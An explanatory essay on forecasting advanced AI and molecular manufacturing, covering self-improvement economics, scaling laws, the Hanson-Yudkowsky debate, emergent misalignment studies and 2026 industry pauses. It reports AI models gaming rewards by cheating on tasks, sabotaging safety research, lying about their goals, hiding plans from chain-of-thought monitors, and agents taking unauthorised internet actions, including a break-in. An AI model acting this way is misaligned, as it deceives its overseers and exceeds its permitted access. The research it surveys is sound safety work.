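Past software gains came while computing power was growing fast, and AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be waiting to run experiments.

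Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose effective research effort is

*R* = *K*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3),

where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is the work of human or AI researchers. If *K* stays fixed, doubling *L* raises *R* by only 26%. The condition for acceleration changes from *r* > 1 to *r*/3 > 1, and all of their central estimates then fail it.

The exponent of two thirds comes from a guess at how AI companies divide their spending between chips and people. If companies spend sensibly, these shares show how valuable a little more of each would be at today's mix. They are a poor guide to what would happen with thousands of times as much research labour per chip, when labour and chips might substitute for each other better or much worse than they do now. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well the two substitute from changes in prices and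 wages, but their results were inconclusive.

Researchers can work around a shortage of chips in several ways. More efficient software lets them run an experiment of the same size with less computing power. They can also use small runs to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them. Progress on fixed hardware would then stop, however clever the researchers were. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they always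 expected larger computers, and they might find algorithms that suit fixed hardware if they had to.

Time is another constraint, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones and training a leading model can take months. The Jones model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so in it a sudden increase in their number produces an equally sudden burst of progress. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

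People may also keep part of the work, such as choosing which questions to pursue or reviewing the results. If they must do a tenth of it, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. Similarly, if two software processes each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts, in which AI development accelerates and then stalls on whatever AI cannot yet improve. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at messier work.

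Hardware, however, is unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on chips and data to improve AI further. This loop could produce acceleration even if software improvements alone would not, although building factories and power stations takes longer than copying software. An estimate of *r* below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, but much weaker evidence against acceleration in general.

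### Measurements from 2026

AI already does part of AI research, so it should be possible to measure directly how much it speeds that research up. Most of the figures come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, an academic group whose lead author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, collected several of them.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times |
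| Anthropic | The same, among its own staff | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic | How often its model made better research decisions than people did | 50% for its 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by AI that writes code for the company | 100 times as large after six months |

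The direction is clear, but none of these measures how much faster AI itself improves. More code may not mean more discoveries. People may misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a controlled METR study in 2025 found that AI made programmers less productive. OpenAI's hundredfold rise could have started from a very small share, and it measures what the company put in rather than what it got out.

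Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into a test. Because AI does only some of the research, they could not assume that effort rises in step with software. They broke the feedback into three links instead. Acceleration sustains itself, without more people or chips, if

(software gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI ability) × (AI ability gained from software) > 1.

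Each term is a ratio of proportional changes. The estimate for the first, the return on research, is about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments had all roughly tripled each year. AI ability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last link, from software efficiency to this index, is about 6.5, which means that one extra point takes roughly 15% more efficient software. With a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. So the cycle keeps itself going only if each extra point of AI ability raises research effort by at least 15%.

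To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's models had since gained 16 points, and its staff reported being four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is a gain of 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff about nine times as productive. The researchers conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

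That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The same paper lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With the growth in effort unchanged, this would double the return on research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the average gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If the true gain was twofold, the top of METR's range, each point added only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The gain per point could also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above both thresholds.

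Watching the pace of progress would not answer the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to Yudkowsky's *k*, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which AI progress gets harder. In this model, small improvements can start to compound before progress visibly accelerates. AI can also improve rapidly while the number is below 1, for example because companies buy more chips.

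Better measurements are possible. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much having less computing power slows their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on running AI for their own research.

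### How one number moved the biological anchors forecast

Getting a rate of progress wrong can shift a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then used trends in the price of computing, in spending and in software efficiency to estimate when somebody could afford to train it, and arrived at a central date of around 2050.

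Cotra had only one study of software efficiency to rely on. In it, OpenAI researchers found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower. Eth and Davidson report a later analysis of language models that found a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, so both the 16-month figure and Cotra's slower assumption fall outside the interval.

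Suppose that an AI will become affordable once software is about a thousand times as efficient as it is now, which takes ten doublings. This takes 13 years if each doubling takes 16 months, but less than seven if each takes eight. An error in the doubling time therefore makes the predicted date wrong too, however careful the forecast's other estimates are.

The studies did not exist yet, but Cotra could have given more weight to the chance that image recognition was a poor guide. Correcting this input would not have made the rest reliable. When she later moved her forecast to an earlier date, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of software progress. With so many uncertain inputs, forecasters can also unknowingly favour values that produce a respectable date.

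The rate is still in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training stage of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. Ten doublings would take 17 years at the lowest rate and three at the highest.

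## Which algorithms and designs will be used

Besides estimating the returns to research, forecasters have to guess which method developers will use, how the resulting systems will behave, and whether another method would have been safer. In 2008, neither side of the best-known debate about the future of AI bet on the method that has since prevailed. After developers adopted it, researchers learned to forecast its average error fairly precisely, but the systems' behaviour kept surprising them.

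### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. In 2011 he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe how a small team would combine a few deep insights of its own with published ones and write an AI that could reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were still missing, and he thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one.

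His main evidence was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people but don't do science, so he inferred that a small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability.

Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from its content, meaning the knowledge, habits and routines it has accumulated. He compared minds to cities. New York is valuable because millions of details work well together, and nobody could outdo it by building a city with a better street plan in the desert. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own tools to build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

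This view led Hanson to praise Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand so that a computer could reason with them. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless. Hanson also thought the first machine intelligences were slightly more likely to be brain emulations (detailed computer copies of scanned human brains) than programs designed by people.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of numbers that training adjusts. In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he was "emphatically not" using them, arguing that someone who doesn't understand how an AI works cannot expect it to behave well. The day before, Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

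Neural networks became popular in 2012 with AlexNet, an image recognition program. Its developers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Most language models now use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, and learn from a large share of the text that people have put online.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, scores each claim by whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what followed.

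| Subject | Closer to what happened |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge (Cyc) is a dead end | Yudkowsky |
| Designed AI comes before brain emulation | Yudkowsky |
| Progress needs a great deal of computing power | Hanson |
| AI designs converge, so improvements spread between projects | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters more than clever design | Unclear |

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though a reader who cared most about Cyc could call it a draw. The last row is unclear because the evidence conflicts. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favour. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools. But language models, which are far more general, depend on enormous amounts of human writing. Hanson was right that an AI would have to inherit much of what people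 already know, but he expected people to enter that knowledge by hand or copy it from brains. Neither man foresaw that a fairly simple network could learn it by predicting text. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which is sharply critical of Yudkowsky's forecasts, grants that Hanson was not imagining anything like deep learning (the use of large neural networks) either.

Hanson did best when he relied on general economic patterns, such as industries' tendency to settle on shared standards, and badly when he picked a particular project. This suggests that some broad features of the winning method were easier to predict than the method itself, although the evidence is only a handful of claims from one debate.

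Yudkowsky has since argued, in partial defence, that the field needed so much computing power because its researchers lacked the insight to manage with less. Nobody has built a human-level AI on an old desktop computer or shown that it is impossible, so the success of large networks does not rule out a later method that needs much less computing power.

### What scaling laws predict

Once developers have settled on a method, some of its future performance becomes predictable. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how bad the guesses are. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average this over a large body of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, training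 data and computing power. Researchers call this kind of regularity a scaling law.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a well-known version in 2022:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

Here *L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A model with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 16%, up from 14%.

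Forecasts from scaling curves can be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that training data should grow as fast as model size, and their model outperformed one four times its size trained with a similar amount of computing power.

Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently. It gets the whole answer right only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%. A gradual improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden new skill at sums. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many of the abrupt jumps other researchers had reported. If so, a forecaster could predict some jumps by tracking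 the right underlying measure, but would first need to know which skill to look for and which smaller steps it depends on.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 had mixed success. Its researchers could use small training runs to predict the final loss and how often the model would solve a selected group of programming problems, but they noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. One test asked models to judge from the odds whether a bet had been wise, when its result suggested the opposite. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, so extrapolation would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but it answered almost perfectly.

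The loss also does not measure whether a model behaves safely. Two models can predict text equally well even if one gives honest advice and the other tries to deceive its users.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a change in behaviour that no scaling law would have predicted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, by training it a little further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it.

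The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they asked the fine-tuned model which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and explained each choice.

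They then varied the data to find the cause. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on the same tasks with secure code. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice.

Before publishing, the team described the experiment to researchers who did not know the result and asked them to predict it. The respondents did not expect what happened. Owain Evans, who led the project, calls this "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, so it does not precisely measure how surprised the field was. It is still better evidence than the recollections of people who said afterwards that they had expected the result.

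Other researchers soon found that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also makes a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice were asked 168 questions outside those subjects and gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

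Researchers at Anthropic made the experiment more realistic. They used something close to the company's normal method for teaching models to program, in which the model is scored on completing tasks. Some of the tasks had loopholes that allowed cheating, and the model learned to cheat. It then behaved badly in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. This version matters more for forecasting than the original because a developer could create such loopholes by mistake.

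### How predictable the effect is

Later experiments showed that emergent misalignment is less uniform than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping the training early mostly avoided the problem. Evans suspects that weaker models often fail to understand why handing over flawed code is bad. If he is right, greater capability could make a model vulnerable to this kind of training, and tests on smaller models would give no warning.

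The measured rates also depend on how researchers count. They usually ask a second AI to score each answer for coherence and alignment, and count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but falls below some alignment score. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, applies the usual method to models trained on harmless data about unusual tastes. After training on one dataset, 5.9% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on another, about scatological tastes, 4.5% did. Either training on harmless but odd data can also make a model misaligned, or the scoring counts merely strange answers as misaligned. Either way, a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that bad training data made a model misaligned.

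Small details of the data can matter as much as its subject. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this effect came from the length of the answers, and the quick improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. A neural network turns each question into a long list of numbers, which they treated as a position in space. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the centre of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to that centre tended to draw the worst answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions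 always drew worse answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that a model's internal state before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

This is progress, but a single answer would be harder to predict than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues grouped the questions in batches of up to 20 and averaged the scores, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the correlation from the layer of the network where it was strongest. They also already knew that emergent misalignment existed. Their method helps to predict which questions a badly trained model will answer worst, while the people in Betley's survey had the harder task of predicting a kind of behaviour that nobody had described.

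The method also has to be applied again to each new dataset. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing an internal pattern they had linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but this made the medical model worse.

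Some remedies hide the problem instead of removing it. Researchers often mix the bad examples with many good ones, and the resulting models pass the standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that such models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek still misbehaved when the prompt put them in a programming context. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes, except that the fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A tester who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about the maritime industry.

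Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Evans tentatively suggests that the text a model learned from describes many people who are generally malicious but hardly any who are malicious only when writing Python, so the model can adopt a generally malicious character more easily. Others point to the intentions implied by the narrow training data or to the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. Without an accepted explanation, nobody can confidently predict which other kinds of training would have similar side effects.

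### Readable reasoning

Some researchers think it hardly matters which method succeeds, because most goals would lead a capable AI to similar dangerous behaviour. Even if they are right, the method affects whether people could notice the danger in time to act. A government could more easily find and regulate AI that needs enormous data centres, as Hanson expected, than AI that runs on a desktop computer in a basement, as Yudkowsky thought possible.

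Whether people can read a model's reasoning also depends on its design. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The network does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation usually has to pass through the written text. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, the misaligned model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

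This advantage could disappear if developers let a model pass long lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. That might make the model faster or more capable, but people would have nothing to read. Training can also make the written record unreliable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning its plans. Developers recognise that readability could be lost, and OpenAI addressed the issue in a public statement in September 2026.

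Evans thinks the chain of thought is useful for catching misaligned models today but is unsure how long this will last. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. But they are still poor at controlling which thoughts they write and which they keep internal, and he has some hope that this will remain true if developers keep using a similar design. Judging whether it will therefore also requires guessing which method developers will use next.

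### Free-living replicators and desktop factories

In molecular manufacturing, the choice of design can change the danger even more, although every design would obey the same physics. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Early proposals had imagined swarms of tiny self-copying machines, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would not need them because a fixed factory could be just as productive.

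A replicator that operates in the open must move around, protect itself from sunlight and stray chemicals, break down whatever material it finds, and store and follow a complete set of instructions for building another replicator. A device inside a desktop factory needs almost none of these abilities. The factory supplies it with purified feedstock, power and instructions, and it stops working if removed. Both designs might use the same arm and chemical reactions, and might even have the same copying time, but only the replicator could spread through a forest.

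Fixed factories could still multiply quickly if their owners used them to build more factories, but unlike free-living replicators, they would need to be supplied with feedstock and power. With a copying time of 10,000 seconds, one factory could become about a billion in three and a half days. If each factory weighed one kilogram, the owners would need a million tonnes of feedstock. At Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram, the last doubling alone would take about 5 terawatts, which is more than all the world's power stations generate on average. The owners could build solar panels as they went or use a more efficient design, but other people would probably notice the build-up.

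Phoenix and Drexler thought manufacturers had little reason to build free-living replicators, because these would be harder to design than a factory and less useful. They recommended prohibiting anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They expected the weapons that factories could make to attract much more investment than replicators would, so they did not conclude that factories were safe.

The choice of design does more to prevent accidents than attacks. Someone who wanted a free-living replicator might use a factory to build one, unless the factory's makers had limited what it could produce and users could not remove the limit.

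## What people, companies and governments will do

How dangerous molecular manufacturing or AI becomes depends partly on who builds it first, how hard competitors race, what governments regulate, who tries to misuse it, and how the public reacts. For example, whether the makers of a desktop factory would limit what it can produce depends on their customers, their competitors and the law.

Who comes first is hard to predict when the competitors are close together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage copied to an online forum (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), he added that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A theft, a lawsuit or a late delivery of chips could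 change the order. The size of the lead also affects how hard companies race, since a company a year ahead has more time for safety testing than one three weeks ahead.

One person may be enough to cause serious harm by misusing a powerful technology. If one person in 100 million (an invented figure) would use it to kill as many people as possible, the world would contain about 80 such people. Nobody could name them in advance, but if the rate were stable, a forecaster could estimate how many attempts a safeguard would have to stop. Forecasters can't use an average like this to predict regulation, because only a few governments matter and a single accident can change what their voters demand.

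### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that no amount of research could make the course of history predictable. He wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against thinkers, Marxists above all, who claimed to have found laws by which societies develop. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
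2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the influence of knowledge. World politics after 1945 depended heavily on nuclear fission, which chemists discovered only in December 1938.

The claim about future knowledge is more controversial, and an essay from Mises Wire calls it the key step. Popper's reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict a discovery in full detail, a person would have to make it. If a chemist in 2003 had predicted the exact tool that CBN Nano Technologies would use to remove silicon atoms, she would have had the design 23 years early.

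But people can often predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing how. When President John F. Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, NASA had not yet decided whether to land the whole spacecraft or send down a small lander from orbit. An engineer could still have expected success, because the physics was familiar and the government was willing to pay. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's loss before they trained it. Such predictions can also fail. Physicists have hoped for practical fusion power since the 1950s, and no power station runs on it yet.

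This reply refutes the claim that future knowledge is wholly unpredictable, but it may not help much with predicting history, because the consequences often depend on how people solve a problem. In 2008 someone could reasonably have predicted that computers would hold conversations. They could not have inferred from this that the computers might write out their reasoning in English, or that training on insecure code might make them praise Nazis.

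Popper accepted that economists and others could predict what would happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge would affect the outcome, and a forecaster can put a probability on a discovery without claiming to know it will happen. His argument therefore works well against anyone who claims to know the one path that history will take, but it does not show that all forecasts are equally bad. This limit matters for the economist Tyler Cowen's use of Popper in the debate about AI.

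### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people's behaviour can change that behaviour, because people can read it and act on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases and later to phase them out. A hole in the ozone layer still opened over Antarctica, but the loss was far smaller than it could have been. When NASA scientists later simulated a world without the agreement, about two thirds of the ozone disappeared by 2065. Someone who looked only at the ozone layer today might think the warning had been exaggerated.

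Let *p* be the probability of disaster that a forecaster publishes, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability once people have reacted. The published forecast is accurate only if

*p* = *f*(*p*).

Suppose that the probability of a disaster is 80% if nobody issues a warning, and that louder warnings lead to stronger precautions, so that publishing a forecast of *p* changes the probability to *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecaster who publishes 80% prompts precautions that cut the probability to 32%, so her forecast is much too high. If she publishes 50%, the precautions cut the probability to exactly 50%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

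Governments often change their response abruptly when a forecast crosses some threshold. Suppose a government does nothing if the forecast probability of disaster is below 50%, but otherwise bans the technology, which cuts the probability from 80% to 10%. Any published forecast below 50% leaves the true probability at 80%, and any other forecast lowers it to 10%, so no single published forecast can be accurate. The forecaster can still give two conditional forecasts, 80% without a ban and 10% with one, and both remain correct whatever the government does.

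Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. A state that expects its rival to build nanofactories for weapons has a reason to build them too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the conviction that AI will inevitably end in doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could be self-fulfilling if it persuaded talented people that safety research was pointless. It could instead frighten governments into preventing the harm, as the ozone warning did. Which is more likely depends on who believes the forecast and what they think they can do about it.

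### The Collingridge dilemma

Warnings are most useful early, when there is the least evidence for them. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car, which in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst problem was dust from unpaved roads. Traffic and exhaust fumes turned out to be worse, but people had rebuilt cities around the car by the time this was plain.

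Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse and technologies whose faults would show up quickly, rather than more effort at prediction. In AI, this favours running a model on the developer's own computers over publishing it for anyone to copy, because a company can switch off or retrain the model it runs but cannot recall the copies. For nanofactories, it favours machines that need regular outside permission to run, provided users cannot remove this restriction.

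The dilemma describes a tendency and has exceptions. Chlorofluorocarbons were part of a large industry when governments restricted them, and companies could replace them because substitutes were available. The dilemma also assumes that people have time to respond once they understand the effects. If replicators could spread in hours, or if AI improved as fast as Yudkowsky feared, there might be too little time for any government to respond after the effects became clear.

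### Determinism and contingency

Collingridge assumed that people can steer a technology at least for a while. Technological determinists doubt this. They think that technology develops largely by its own logic, with each invention making the next one possible, and that society has to adapt. Their best evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for it on the same day in 1876, so Americans would have had telephones even if Bell had given up.

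A list of inventions leaves out the possible technologies that nobody pursued, however many there were. People also abandon technologies they have started to develop. The United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build nuclear-powered bombers before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. People who argue that events could easily have gone differently cite decisions like this one.

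A person can believe that a technology is bound to arrive and still think its consequences are open. Amodei is close to this position. He calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he thinks the risks depend on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

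Amodei runs a company that builds AI, so it suits him to hold that AI is coming whatever Anthropic does and that the world is safer if careful companies build it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice can make the risks acceptable, and that a company racing to set an example gives others a reason to race. The conflict of interest does not make Amodei wrong. His claim that choices affect the risk is easy to accept, since a developer who does no testing will miss faults that testing would reveal. But the claim that the right choices would make the risk very small needs separate evidence, because it is a prediction about systems nobody has built.

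### The 2003 nanotechnology Act

Molecular manufacturing has been for decades at the stage when Collingridge thought a technology would be easy to steer. In the United States, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five federal agencies, nearly half of it for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research.

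Congress also ordered two special studies from the National Research Council. One, according to the U.S. Code, was to find out whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a way of making materials and devices at the molecular scale. The other was on the responsible development of nanotechnology, and its assigned topics included self-replicating machines.

The term "self-assembly" left out Drexler's proposal, in which machines would put the molecules in place. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), from the news site Nanotechnology Now, protested that the Act "omits any possibility of studying the feasibility of molecular manufacturing". It warned that people could be "taken by surprise" without research into the technology's promise and dangers.

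They feared that nobody would study the question, but the National Research Council committee decided after some discussion to add it. Someone who had read only the Act would not have predicted this. The same committee set aside the more exotic dangers as premature, although Congress had listed some of them. In both cases, a small group of scientists influenced what the government learned more than the wording of the law did.

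Most of the money went to new materials, tiny devices, measuring instruments and laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* gives 2008 as the last year for which the Act authorised agency spending. It also lists challenges, including keeping the country's technological lead, manufacturing nanotechnology products on a commercial scale, and protecting health and the environment. A forecaster who knew how governments fund research might have expected this pattern of spending. Agencies tend to support existing groups of researchers who can promise results within a few years, and hardly anyone was then trying to build Drexler's machines.

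In 2003 Congress could have influenced the technology's development at little cost. One per cent of the money it authorised, about $37 million, could have paid for many experiments on placing atoms. But Congress had little evidence of whether the technology would work, let alone whether the country should speed it up or slow it down.

A determinist could argue that the decision changed little in the end, since a private Canadian company is now doing some of the missing experiments. Someone who stresses contingency could answer that the experiments came two decades late, and that the delay might decide whether molecular manufacturing arrives before or after very capable AI. Nobody can test these views by rerunning the period with a different budget.

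### The reversals of 2026

AI companies and governments changed course several times in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

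Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, although the new policy would have led people to expect it to slow down less. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so.

The larger surprise came that summer. In July many of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic then paused some of its own training because agents in its test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

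In September Amodei went further and called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced of this "over the last few months", partly because AI had begun to advance much faster around the summer. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, as did Elon Musk. Later that month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

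The White House also appears to have changed direction, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In June, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine leading models before their release. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would largely police themselves. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of its board review the results.

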